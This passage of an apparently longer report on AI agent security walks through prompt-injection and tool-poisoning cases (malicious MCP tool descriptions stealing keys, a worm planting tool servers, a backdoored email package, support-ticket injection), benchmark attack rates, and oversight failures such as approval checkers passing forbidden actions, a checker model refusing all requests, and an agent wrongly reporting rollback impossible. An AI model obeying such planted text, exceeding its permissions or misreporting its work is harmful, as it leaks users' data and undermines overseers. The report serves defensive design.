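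The prompt for the shop's agent could contain the same kind of false statement, even though the agent isn't meant to attack anyone. If the developers write "You can only contact the courier and the payment service" but never configure the network to enforce this, the agent can still contact any server on the internet.

### Who maintains these checks

Raza and colleagues' version of AI TRiSM puts all of these controls, including the sandbox, under application security. Gartner divides them among its layers, with products that inspect live output in runtime enforcement, and sandboxes and network allowlists in the infrastructure layer. Escaping and parameterised queries are ordinary application security, which Gartner counts as traditional protection.

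The shop's developers would write the schema and the queries, but whoever runs its servers would maintain the allowlist. If the developers add a second courier, they will need that person to approve a new host, and under pressure someone may open the network to every destination to get the feature working. The inventory should therefore record each agent's approved hosts, with a named owner and a reason for each host.

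Both groups also need evidence that the limits work. The shop can register a domain, have a test program in the sandbox request an address under it, and check the domain's DNS logs for a lookup. A test that only checked whether the connection was blocked could miss data leaving through DNS lookups, the route SalesBleed used. The test takes a few seconds, so the shop can run it before every release and whenever someone changes the network.

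## Risks from third-party tools, connectors and other agents

When the shop adds a second courier, it can easily approve the new host. But if the courier offers parcel tracking through an MCP server, the shop is also connecting its agent to software that another company writes, runs and changes.

The courier supplies a name and a description for each tool, and the shop's program puts both into the model's input. The model uses them to decide which tool to call and how, so the courier is in effect writing part of the agent's instructions. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that an agent may prefer a malicious tool because its name or description makes it look more relevant. If the tool's code runs on the courier's computers, the shop can't inspect it. The shop also gives the courier some data, at least a parcel number, and often a credential. Unless the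 shop takes steps to prevent it, the courier can later change the description or the code without the shop's approval.

### Four ways a connector can fail

A tool's description can itself be malicious. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment with a tool for adding two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description led Cursor, a coding agent, to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the whole argument.

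Attackers were using this method by February 2026, when a worm known as SANDWORM_MODE spread through 19 packages on npm, a public repository of JavaScript software. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that the worm installed its own MCP server on developers' computers and added it to the settings of AI coding assistants, so nobody had to approve it. According to SC Media, the server offered three tools with ordinary names, such as `lint_check`, whose descriptions contained instructions to steal credentials. CrowdStrike investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours and could turn only two into alerts reliable enough to show customers, because coding assistants and build systems routinely do much the same things.

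A tool can also change after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed it as malicious that September. The security company Koi found the change and traced it to one added line of code. Postmark, the email service whose name the package used, was not involved. Koi guessed from download numbers that about 300 organisations were affected. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove copies already installed.

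In other cases the supplier is honest, but its server has a fault or an attacker breaks into it. In one incident that involved no attacker, Asana, which makes work-management software, disclosed that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed one organisation's data to users in another (quoted in UpGuard, 2025).

Composio, which supplies ready-made connectors for agents, had a more serious incident in May 2026 (Composio, 2026). An attacker got into an internal agent that monitored Composio's connectors, then used it to register malicious tool definitions and run code in the environment that executes tool calls. The leak included 5,001 connections to GitHub accounts, and the attacker probably had access to 5,241 customer keys for Composio. Composio could not revoke some of the credentials it held, so their owners had to revoke them. One application built on the service disabled all its Composio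 integrations, according to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026).

Finally, a connector with no faults can still deliver hostile content. Willison (2025) summarises an attack that the security company Cato Networks demonstrated on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes support-desk software. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee asks an agent to deal with it. The agent follows the instructions, using the employee's permissions, and copies internal data into the ticket for the outsider to read. Inspecting the connector would not have revealed a fault, because the tool's description was accurate and its code worked as intended.

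### Reading through one service and acting through another

In the Atlassian demonstration, hostile text came in and data went out through the same service. An agent with several integrations can read hostile text through one and act on it through another. Suppose the courier's tracker returns a parcel's status with an added instruction to send all delivery confirmations to a new email address. The tracker can't send email itself, but the shop's agent may send Anna's details to that address if the program lets the model choose the recipient.

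A malicious server can do harm even if the agent never calls its tool. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious tool's description contained instructions for using the email tool, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The log showed calls only to the trusted tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore recommends isolating data flows as well as servers, so that a secret obtained through one tool can't automatically become an argument to another.

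*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) measures how often attacks through integrations succeed. It imitates 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and has 215 scenarios. In each one, an honest user makes an ordinary request, and a language model acting as the attacker plants text where the agent will read it. The attacking model is told which tools the service offers and has up to five attempts, with feedback after each.

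The planted text avoids obvious commands and exploits details that the user left open. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update a customer's account note and email a summary to the account owner. A line in the note gives a new address for summaries, and the agent uses it. Other attacks add a link to the agent's reply or change the wording of a message that goes to the right person.

| Model | Attack success rate without a defence |
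|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
| Three GPT-5.4 models | 64% to 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Gemini models | 79% to 81% |

These rates include partial successes, and they are higher than a random set of scenarios would produce, because Dingeto and Leeney generated 1,731 candidates and used only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku. They rely on the differences between models rather than the rates themselves, and attribute the 47-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku to alignment training. But their selection widens that gap, since Haiku is the only model on which an attack had to work for a scenario to be included. The high rates for the GPT and Gemini models are better evidence that the problem is widespread.

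The breakdown by service is less reliable. It gives Gemini 3 Flash an attack success rate of just over 50% across about half of the scenarios, so the overall rate couldn't reach 81% even if every attack in the remaining scenarios succeeded. The breakdown probably predates a rerun that fixed 75 cases in which the attacking model had failed.

Attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases when the user's request explicitly ruled out the extra action, for example by telling the agent to update only one field. Few scenarios tested this, but the result suggests that the shop should word its fixed request narrowly. Dingeto and Leeney recommend guarding against changed recipients by taking the reply address from the original message's sender instead of its text.

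They also trained AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that checks each tool result before the model reads it. On three models, it cut the success rate of previously successful attacks from 86–88% to 10–11%. It flagged none of 110 harmless results, but with a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, which would be 540 of the shop's 20,000 emails a year.

Dingeto and Leeney tested the classifier by replaying the same attacks, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to it. The classifier relies on recurring surface features, such as fake audit notices, which are easy to reword. Its detection rate fell from 99% to 86% when the attacks came from GPT-5.4-mini, which had written none of the training examples.

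In a further 50 scenarios, one service supplied the hostile text and another carried out the action. Attacks still succeeded 68% of the time on Haiku, the only model tested this way, and AgentRedGuard detected 88% of the hostile text. Restricting each service separately would not have stopped these attacks, because each received only calls it was supposed to accept.

### Messages from other agents

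Another agent can also be a source of untrusted text. Suppose the shop gives refund permission only to an agent that never sees the customer's email. A first agent reads that Anna's lampshade is missing but wrongly reports that the whole lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. The refund agent refunds €40 based on this report, and a third agent saves a note that Anna received a broken lamp. The last two agents acted reasonably on what they received, but neither had access to the email that would have revealed the mistake. Instructions planted in Anna's email might have led the first agent to produce a false report that looked just as ordinary.

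*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested how 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to dangerous requests from other agents. The agents in the tests had access to a command line, and the request to run a malicious program reached the model in one of three ways.

| Source of the request | Models that ran the program at least once |
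|---|---|
| The user's own message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden text in a retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

A model counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded at least once in up to 18 trials, so the table does not show how often each attack worked. With the most effective wording, the document attack succeeded on 78% of the models, and the request from another agent succeeded on all of them. Five models recognised the program from a user's message as malicious but still ran it.

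Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their results fit that explanation, but the three requests also differed in wording. The user's message and the document surrounded the command with urgent, suspicious language, whereas the first agent passed on the bare command. The second agent's only job was to carry out such instructions, so either its role or the missing warning signs could explain the difference in results. Sending the same bare command by all three routes would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a model was less likely to recognise the attack when another agent forwarded it than when the model read the original document.

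When agents were limited to a tool that only tested network connections, malicious requests from another agent failed on all three models tested, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and ignored the rest. The direct and document attacks still worked because the models put extra commands in the address field and the tool ran them. Checking that the field contained a valid address would have prevented this. With a different tool that had an option to start other programs, requests from another agent succeeded again on all three models.

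Agents can sign their messages so that the shop's refund agent can verify who sent a request and that nobody altered it on the way. This prevents an outsider from posing as the first agent. Signing would have made no difference in the experiment, because the request really did come from the first agent. A signed message can still contain content from a stranger's email.

The message therefore needs to carry the labels of the data it was based on. The connected CaMeL agents described earlier lost these labels. The shop can also restrict the message to an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The refund program should then look up the order itself and apply the rules it would use if the customer had asked directly, because a request gains no authority by passing through another agent.

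### Why approving a tool's name is not enough

Microsoft (2026) describes how an attack could get past a tool allowlist. In its illustrative scenario, a finance team's agent uses an outside MCP server to check suppliers' bank details. An update to the server keeps the tool's name and the summary users see, but adds an instruction to the description the model reads. The agent then attaches a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to each call. This passes all three checks because the tool's name is still on the allowlist, the server is an approved destination, and the employee using the agent is permitted to read the invoices.

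To catch the change, the program has to compare the whole tool definition with the approved one. It can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, which in practice changes whenever the text does. The program allows the tool only if

H(d_now) = H(d_approved)

where H is the hash function and d is the full definition, including the name, the description and the schema for arguments. *MCP-38* (2026) found that MCP clients did not alert users when a definition changed, so the shop may have to build this check itself. *MCP-38* also lists several other ways a tool can change, which a hash of the definition doesn't always detect.

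| Change | Does the hash detect it? | Further control |
|---|---|---|
| New description | Yes | Review the full text before approving it |
| New code behind the same description | No | Run a fixed, reviewed copy of the server |
| Altered package that the server depends on | No | Fix the versions and hashes of those packages too |
| Server moves to another address | Only if the hash includes the address | Block unapproved destinations |
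| Many small changes over time | Yes, each one | Compare the new version with the first approved one |

The postmark-mcp theft belongs in the second row. Koi reports that only the code changed, so hashing the description would not have detected the change. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15, so that its systems installed only that version, would have kept the harmless package. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) suggests that companies could keep their own reviewed copies of tools. Security fixes then no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to watch for them. If a tool runs only on the supplier's servers, the shop has no code to pin and can only limit what the tool receives and what its results may influence.

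A publisher can also sign its tool definitions. The signature lets the shop reject a forged update, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious version. Hashes and signatures therefore work best together, with a person reviewing each new version. Microsoft recommends treating a changed tool description like a changed system prompt. The reviewer needs to see everything the model will read, and should question anything that seems unrelated to the tool's purpose, such as a mention of email in a parcel tracker's description.

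A company can reduce what it has to review by using an approved registry, a list of publishers and servers it has checked. Microsoft also advises turning off settings that allow every tool on a server. A registry that confirmed publishers' identities would have rejected postmark-mcp, because Postmark had not published an MCP server on npm. Checking the developer's reputation would probably not have helped, since Koi found that the developer had a real name and a history of legitimate projects.

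Large public marketplaces are a weaker safeguard. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that the software behind add-ons changed after approval.

### Separate credentials and a list of components

Each connector should have its own credential that allows only what its tools need. AuthZed describes a demonstration from May 2025 in which a public post on GitHub led an agent to copy private code to a public page. The agent could read the private code while working on the public project because one access token covered both. A token limited to the public project would have prevented the leak.

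Employees can also grant broad access on their own. Context AI, which makes software for working with AI agents, disclosed in its *Security Update* (2026) that an attacker had probably stolen access tokens belonging to some of its users. One of those users, an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel, had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All". The attacker appears to have used that employee's token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, so a review of Vercel's official suppliers would have missed the connection.

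The shop's parcel tracker needs a parcel number and a key that can only look up parcels. The risk register put the loss from an altered tracker at €150,000 because the tracker could copy customer data. The tracker has much less to copy if the program never sends it names or addresses, but its results can still contain planted text.

To keep track of these details, the shop needs a machine-readable list of what its agent consists of. This extends a software bill of materials to prompts, tool definitions and credentials. A simplified entry might look like this:

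```
agent: support-agent
model: exact version
prompt_hash: 7c1e...
tool: track_parcel
  server: mcp.courier.example
  definition_hash: 91ab...
  credential: courier-key-2, parcel lookup only
  receives: parcel number
  owner: head of logistics
sends_messages_to: refund-agent
```

When a connector is reported as compromised, a program can search these lists to find every affected agent. It can also compare each list with the agent's actual settings. This would reveal an unapproved server registered by a worm like SANDWORM_MODE, unless the worm could also edit the list. The lists should identify credentials by name only, because including the credentials themselves would make the lists worth stealing.

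In AI TRiSM, governance covers approving publishers, assigning owners, reviewing changes and maintaining the component list. The infrastructure layer covers pinned packages, stored credentials and the keys that agents use to sign messages. Blocking a changed tool when an agent calls it is runtime enforcement, but it works only if someone has recorded the approved version.

The two groups have to agree in advance on what happens when a definition changes. If the courier rewrites its description on a Friday evening, the program can disable tracking and have the agent tell customers that parcel information is temporarily unavailable. The shop loses some goodwill until the owner reviews the new text on Monday. A payment tool is harder to leave switched off for a weekend, so it needs an owner, or a deputy, who can review a change at short notice.

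## Monitoring, approval and change control in operation

Besides confirming that a tool's definition hasn't changed, the shop's program has to check who a call is for, what it would do and how much money has already gone out that day. It makes these checks at a runtime enforcement point, a place in the program that every tool call has to pass through before anything takes effect.

### One refund, step by step

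Suppose Anna's email about the broken lamp leads the model to propose a €40 refund on order 4417.

1. The program holds the call before it reaches the payment service and checks that the arguments fit the schema.
2. It attaches facts that the model can't edit, such as the verified sender, the order's owner and price, earlier refunds and the agent's current version.
3. A policy engine compares the call and these facts with the shop's rules and returns a verdict.
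4. The program runs the call, changes it and then runs it, holds it for an employee, or refuses it.
5. The program logs the call, the facts, the verdict and the result.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes a component that handles only the third step. The application sends it a complete snapshot of the facts and enforces the verdict it returns. The component stores nothing between decisions, so the application has to supply running totals, such as the day's refunds. It also fails closed, so it blocks a call when something goes wrong. If the shop's order database is down, nobody can confirm that the order is Anna's, and the refund has to wait.

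The shop's refund policy could be this short:

```
refund(order, amount)
  deny    if any fact needed below is missing
  deny    if order.owner is not the verified sender
  deny    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.price
  deny    if the parcel arrived more than 30 days ago
  deny    if the shop has already refunded the full price
  modify  if amount > order.price - order.refunded:
              amount = order.price - order.refunded
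  deny    if refunds_today + amount > 500
  ask     if amount > 50
  allow
```

The engine checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first deny, ask or allow. Anna's refund reaches the last line. If the shop has already refunded €10 for a scratch, the sixth rule reduces her €40 to €30. The third rule refuses a €180 request for the lamp instead of cutting it to €40, because the reduced payment would look ordinary and hide a clear sign of an error or an attack.

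Two refunds that arrive together can exceed the daily limit if the program checks both against the same total. The program should check the total and reserve the amount in one database operation. Approvals can go wrong in similar ways. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes tests for systems that authorise agents' work, including tests for expired approvals, reused approvals and a race between the approval and the action. An employee's approval of a €90 refund should cover only that amount on that order, and should be valid once and for a limited time. The program should also check the refund against the policy again just before it pays.

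### Fixed rules and a model as judge

A fixed rule can compare an amount with a price, but it can't check whether a photograph shows a broken lamp or whether a reply makes a promise the shop won't keep. A model acting as judge can attempt these checks, but its verdicts are harder to predict, and it adds a second model that hostile text can mislead.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the models that approve actions on the user's behalf in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents carried out 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the benchmark listed what they were allowed to change in each task. The approval models allowed between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded those limits and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, so the test gave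 no good evidence that they could tell the two groups apart.

Most of these misses happened because the checkers' input left out the rule that the action broke. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the missing rule to each request and ran the checkers on the same actions again.

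| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Stronger models didn't reliably help. A stronger checker for Codex approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the standard one. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage. The product treats a refusal as a block, which is the only reason the model missed just 1 of 24 forbidden actions. On another set of 224 permitted actions, it raised false blocks from 23 to 134. With no change of model, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions in three runs.

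The original requests and the added sentences were together exact enough to reproduce every label in the benchmark, so ordinary code with the right facts about each file could have applied them without the remaining misses. A company should use a judge only for questions it can't reduce to such a rule, and should give the judge its rules in writing too.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) points out that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is malicious, and that attackers have manipulated such detectors. In the paper's design, SARA, untrusted text can supply a fact, such as a file's name, but only the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls can authorise an action. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in its four main tests, although SARA still relies on fallible judgements about meaning. The shop could reduce its judge's exposure to hostile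 text by showing it the proposed call and the order record without the email. Some hostile text could still reach the judge through the reply that the model wrote.

### Enforcement, approval and taint tracking in one test

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compared such controls on 13 tasks with 12 tools. In each attack, an agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction and proposed its next calls. A separate program then checked whether any executed call had an effect that the task didn't authorise. Each defence was tested against 156 attacks on each of two small open-weight models.

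The study included four enforcement programs of increasing strictness. The first checks only the tool's name. The second also does a simple comparison of the arguments, and the third is a hardened version that resists tricks such as disguised file paths. The fourth allows only the specific calls that the task needs and stops confidential data from leaving.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
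|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning and marked text | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Check of the tool's name | 42% | 67% |
| Simple check of arguments | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened check of arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Only the calls the task needs | 1% | 8% |

With the strictest program in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the program blocked nearly all of these calls. All 14 that got through came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the planted text made the report false. The program did not reduce the agents' usefulness. The smaller model completed 71% of ordinary tasks with it and 50% without any defence, because the program also blocked unauthorised calls the model made when it was not under attack.

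The comparison somewhat favours the strictest program, because its permissions match the list that the test uses to define an attack. A company has to write that list itself and will leave things out. On the larger model, the detector still did better than the strictest program, but the attacks were fixed and nobody had tuned them to defeat the detector. The simple warning helped one model and barely affected the other, so Aljumaily and colleagues recommend retesting such defences on every model.

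They tested human approval and taint tracking only in simulation. Taint tracking here marks a session once the agent has read untrusted text, after which even minor changes need approval. The simulated reviewer catches a bad call with probability

h = 0.9 × 0.93ᵏ

where k is the number of earlier requests or attempts, before a further reduction for workload. After ten of them, h is about 44%. A compromised model that kept asking eventually got a severe action approved in every episode when the reviewer was the only defence. Automatically refusing everything after the first request reduced that to 17%. Behind the strictest program, approval for severe actions added nothing, because the program had already blocked them. Reviewing minor actions in tainted sessions reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale.

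These results depend on assumptions about the reviewer, so they are better evidence for putting enforcement before approval than for any particular number. The taint rule would also be of little use to the shop because every run starts with a stranger's email, so staff would have to approve almost everything.

### Guardian agents and independence

Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) describes three uses for guardian agents, which are automated supervisors of other agents. Reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track actions for a person or program to follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent runs. Gartner's description covers fixed checks as well as AI, so the shop's refund policy could be part of a guardian agent.

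Gartner's Market Guide of February 2026 calls for supervisors that belong to the company using the agents and work across all its platforms. Orchid Security, which sells identity software and so has an interest in this conclusion, quotes the guide in an article on The Hacker News. The argument is that a cloud provider can supervise agents on its own platform but cannot monitor them when they call tools or hand over work elsewhere. A vendor that supervises its own agent also has a reason to play down its failures.

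Independence has drawbacks, however. A supervisor built as a gateway can inspect only the traffic that teams send through it, while a module inside the agent's platform can inspect more but governs only that platform. An outside supervisor also needs access to a company's data and the power to block its work, which makes it another supplier to vet and an attractive target. Gartner says that most deployments are prototypes or pilots, and no one has yet measured whether independent supervisors catch more than built-in ones.

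The shop already has the most important kind of independence, because its refund policy runs in its own code whichever company supplies the model. A separate product makes more sense for a company with hundreds of agents on several platforms.

### The Agent Control Standard

An outside supervisor can stop a tool call only if the agent's platform pauses and waits for a decision. The Agent Control Standard defines a common way to do this. As Fogel (2026) explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, the platform runs a hook before an action. The hook is a piece of code that sends the tool, arguments, identity and earlier turns to a guardian agent, which can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. Other hooks cover events such as memory writes and the start of a new agent. The standard also specifies a log format and a component list that stays current while the agent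 runs.

Version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026, and in September OWASP announced that the project had been donated to it. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor, and two people from Zenity are coordinators, according to TechIntelPro. Both companies sell security for agents, which creates a conflict of interest that the free and open specification limits but does not remove.

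A public copy of the Agent Control Standard project's roadmap describes version 0.1 as a preview made up of documentation, definitions and requirements. Version 1 is due to add a working instrumented agent and a sample guardian, and version 2 is due to add converters to the usual component-list formats. MCP itself is not due to be extended to support deny and modify until version 3. A product could therefore advertise support for the standard without being able to block anything, so a buyer should ask to see it refuse a call. The buyer should also check which standard the seller means, because Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials.

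### Logs that explain an action

Suppose the shop finds that its agent refunded €40 for a lamp that never broke. To reconstruct what happened, someone needs a record of roughly this kind:

```
action:    refund, order 4417, €40
run:       88213, step 2, with date and time
for:       Anna, sender verified by mail server
agent:     support-agent, release 31
input:     hash and location of the stored copy
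facts:     price €40, refunded €0, refunds_today €120
verdict:   allow, policy version 12, last rule
approval:  not required
result:    payment reference, completed in 0.8 s
```

Reviewers must be able to trace a release number, such as 31, to the exact model, prompt and tool definitions in use at the time. For an action that needed approval, the log should also contain the name of the employee who reviewed it and the text shown on the approval screen. The log must also include refused tool calls, since they may be the first sign of an attack.

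*XAIP Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a signed record for each tool call. The record includes who acted, who delegated the task, which tool ran, whether it succeeded and how long it took. It identifies inputs and outputs without disclosing them, which protects customers' data. An investigator therefore needs a stored copy to see what the model read. The signature doesn't prove that the action was correct, and even when the caller and agent both sign, they could have colluded.

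The shop could instead ask the agent why it made the refund. The answer would be new text from the same kind of model, based on an input that may still contain the hostile email. If that email gave a plausible reason, such as an invented returns policy, the answer would probably repeat it. Reasoning that the model wrote before the call is more useful because it may show what the model was responding to, but it can also leave out the text that led to the call. The Replit agent said that a rollback would not work, but the recovery succeeded.

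A better test of the cause is to rerun the agent from the stored input in a copy of the system that makes no real payments. If the agent issues the refund in 18 of 20 runs with a certain delivery note and in none of 20 without it, the note very probably caused the refund. Anthropic used such reruns to investigate its models' attacks on real companies. The method works only if the shop has kept the full input and can still run the same model.

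This gives AI TRiSM's explainability pillar a practical use. The shop needs to know which text led to the call, which rule allowed it and who can change that rule, but it rarely needs an account of what happened inside the model.

### Nine real alerts out of 1,009

Logs and detectors help only if someone can act on their output. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

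| | Calls | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,009 |

Only about 0.9% of the alerts are real. At two minutes each, checking them all takes almost 34 hours a day, more than four full-time employees can work. Catching every attack would add one real alert but leave the thousand false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

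It is easier to have the detector check fewer calls. If 95,000 of the calls only read data, and fixed permissions already limit what each can read, the company can restrict alerts to the 5,000 calls that change something or send data out. If all 10 hostile calls are among them, the detector raises about 59 alerts, which take two hours to review, and 9 of them (about 15%) are real.

### How people approve agent actions

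An approval request is also an alert, and people who see many harmless ones learn to click through them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The rejected plans suggest that users do read some requests, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

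A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which only 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not protecting their own work, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Yang and colleagues found far more misses in Anthropic's checker, but they tested it on actions that looked routine and broke unstated rules.

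People outside the software industry did better when they had fewer requests to review and the requests were in plain language, but they still allowed many actions they should have blocked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

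| Who decided | Actions beyond the request that were blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, which asked about some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules that the participant wrote in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants in the third group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but participants also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one, but it still shows that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

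Uninformative approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, suggests telling users whether they can undo an action. It also warns that a system that learns from approvals shouldn't treat repeated ones as a sign of trust, since they may come from habit or fatigue.

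*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Microsoft's recommendation that only high-impact or uncertain actions go to a person for approval. It also cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that could wear reviewers down or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. The shop follows Microsoft's recommendation by having an employee approve refunds over €50, which number about 200 a year, or four a week. Each request should show the order, the price, earlier refunds and the customer's own words, all taken from the shop's records and not from the model's summary. The program should also limit how many requests one customer's emails can create.

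### Releasing, reversing and shutting down

An agent can change even if nobody edits its code, for example when the provider replaces the model behind a general name. Raza and colleagues' ModelOps pillar covers controlling such changes. The shop would give one release number to a fixed combination of model, system prompt, tool definitions, policy and knowledge-base settings. Changing any of these would create a new release that needs its own tests and approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* recommends checking that the approval process rejects an outdated policy, evidence from the wrong version, and model or tool changes missing from the release record.

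Security tests before release should include every attack that has worked before, along with ordinary requests the agent must still complete. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* introduces a tool for defining and rerunning such scenarios. The shop also needs to test with attacks its developers haven't seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten Anthropic's automatic checker and held others back. After Anthropic improved the checker, it caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though testing only the earlier failures would not have revealed the new ones.

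A release can then start in shadow mode, in which the new agent proposes calls and the program records them without running them. After that, the agent handles a share of real emails under a lower refund cap. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarises similar government advice to start with low-risk tasks and data that isn't sensitive. The share of emails determines how long the trial takes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of emails, the shop needs about 300 emails. It receives around 385 a week, so a trial on 5% of them would take almost four months, while a trial on half would take less than two weeks.

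Rollback means restoring the whole previous release, because an old prompt may not work with a new tool. It doesn't reverse refunds or recall emails, and it leaves behind any memory notes that the faulty release wrote. The shop should label each note with its release number so that it can find the ones to review. It also needs to know whether the provider still offers the old model.

If an attacker may have obtained a credential, the shop has to stop the agent and revoke its keys and tokens with each service that accepts them, using the component list to identify those services. Staff should preserve the logs and a copy of the agent's memory before cleaning up, then issue new keys with the same narrow permissions. As the Composio theft showed, a supplier can't always revoke credentials on its customers' behalf, so the list needs a contact for each one. Before restarting the agent, someone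 should try the old keys and confirm that every service rejects them.

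## A measured test: redesigning a medical reporting application

Kearns redesigned a whole medical application based on AI TRiSM's five principles, and attacked it before and after the redesign. Most experiments on agent security test one kind of defence on a benchmark. The study is also a rare attempt to measure AI TRiSM's effect on security.

### The application and its attackers

The application writes reports on hospital visits. It runs on Mendix, a low-code platform that lets developers build software largely from ready-made parts. An agent combines the details of a visit with the patient's record and produces a PDF. If the doctor hasn't entered a treatment, the agent recommends one. For Covid-19 visits, it also uses the patient's chest X-ray.

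An attacker could steal patient records, misuse the agent's tools or falsify a report. A false report may do the most harm, because a missed infection can delay isolation and treatment. Kearns tested three kinds of attacker, using synthetic patient data:

- In knowledge-base poisoning, the attacker adds text to the documents that the agent searches, such as a fake system update.
- In data-field injection, the attacker writes in an ordinary field of the record. The text might look like a doctor's note that recommends a different Covid-19 diagnosis.
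- In client-side network injection, a user intercepts the request that their own browser sends and edits it, for example by substituting the number of another patient's visit.

Kearns also discusses a malicious MCP server but didn't test one.

### The two designs

In the insecure baseline, a single agent does all the work:

1. The application copies the data for the prompt from its database into a temporary object in the user's browser.
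2. The browser sends the object's contents back with the request for a report.
3. One agent receives all the patient, hospital and X-ray data, along with every tool, and writes the report.

The database's access rules don't carry over to the temporary copy, so a user can read and change the copied data before the model receives it. In one demonstration, an injected instruction made the agent reveal a patient's details even though the attacker had supplied nothing to identify the patient.

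The redesigned workflow divides the job among several agents:

1. The server builds the prompt from stored records, so the browser never holds it.
2. A screening step compares the incoming text with known injection phrases and rejects close matches. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other.
3. A patient search agent finds the record and passes on the fields that later agents need.
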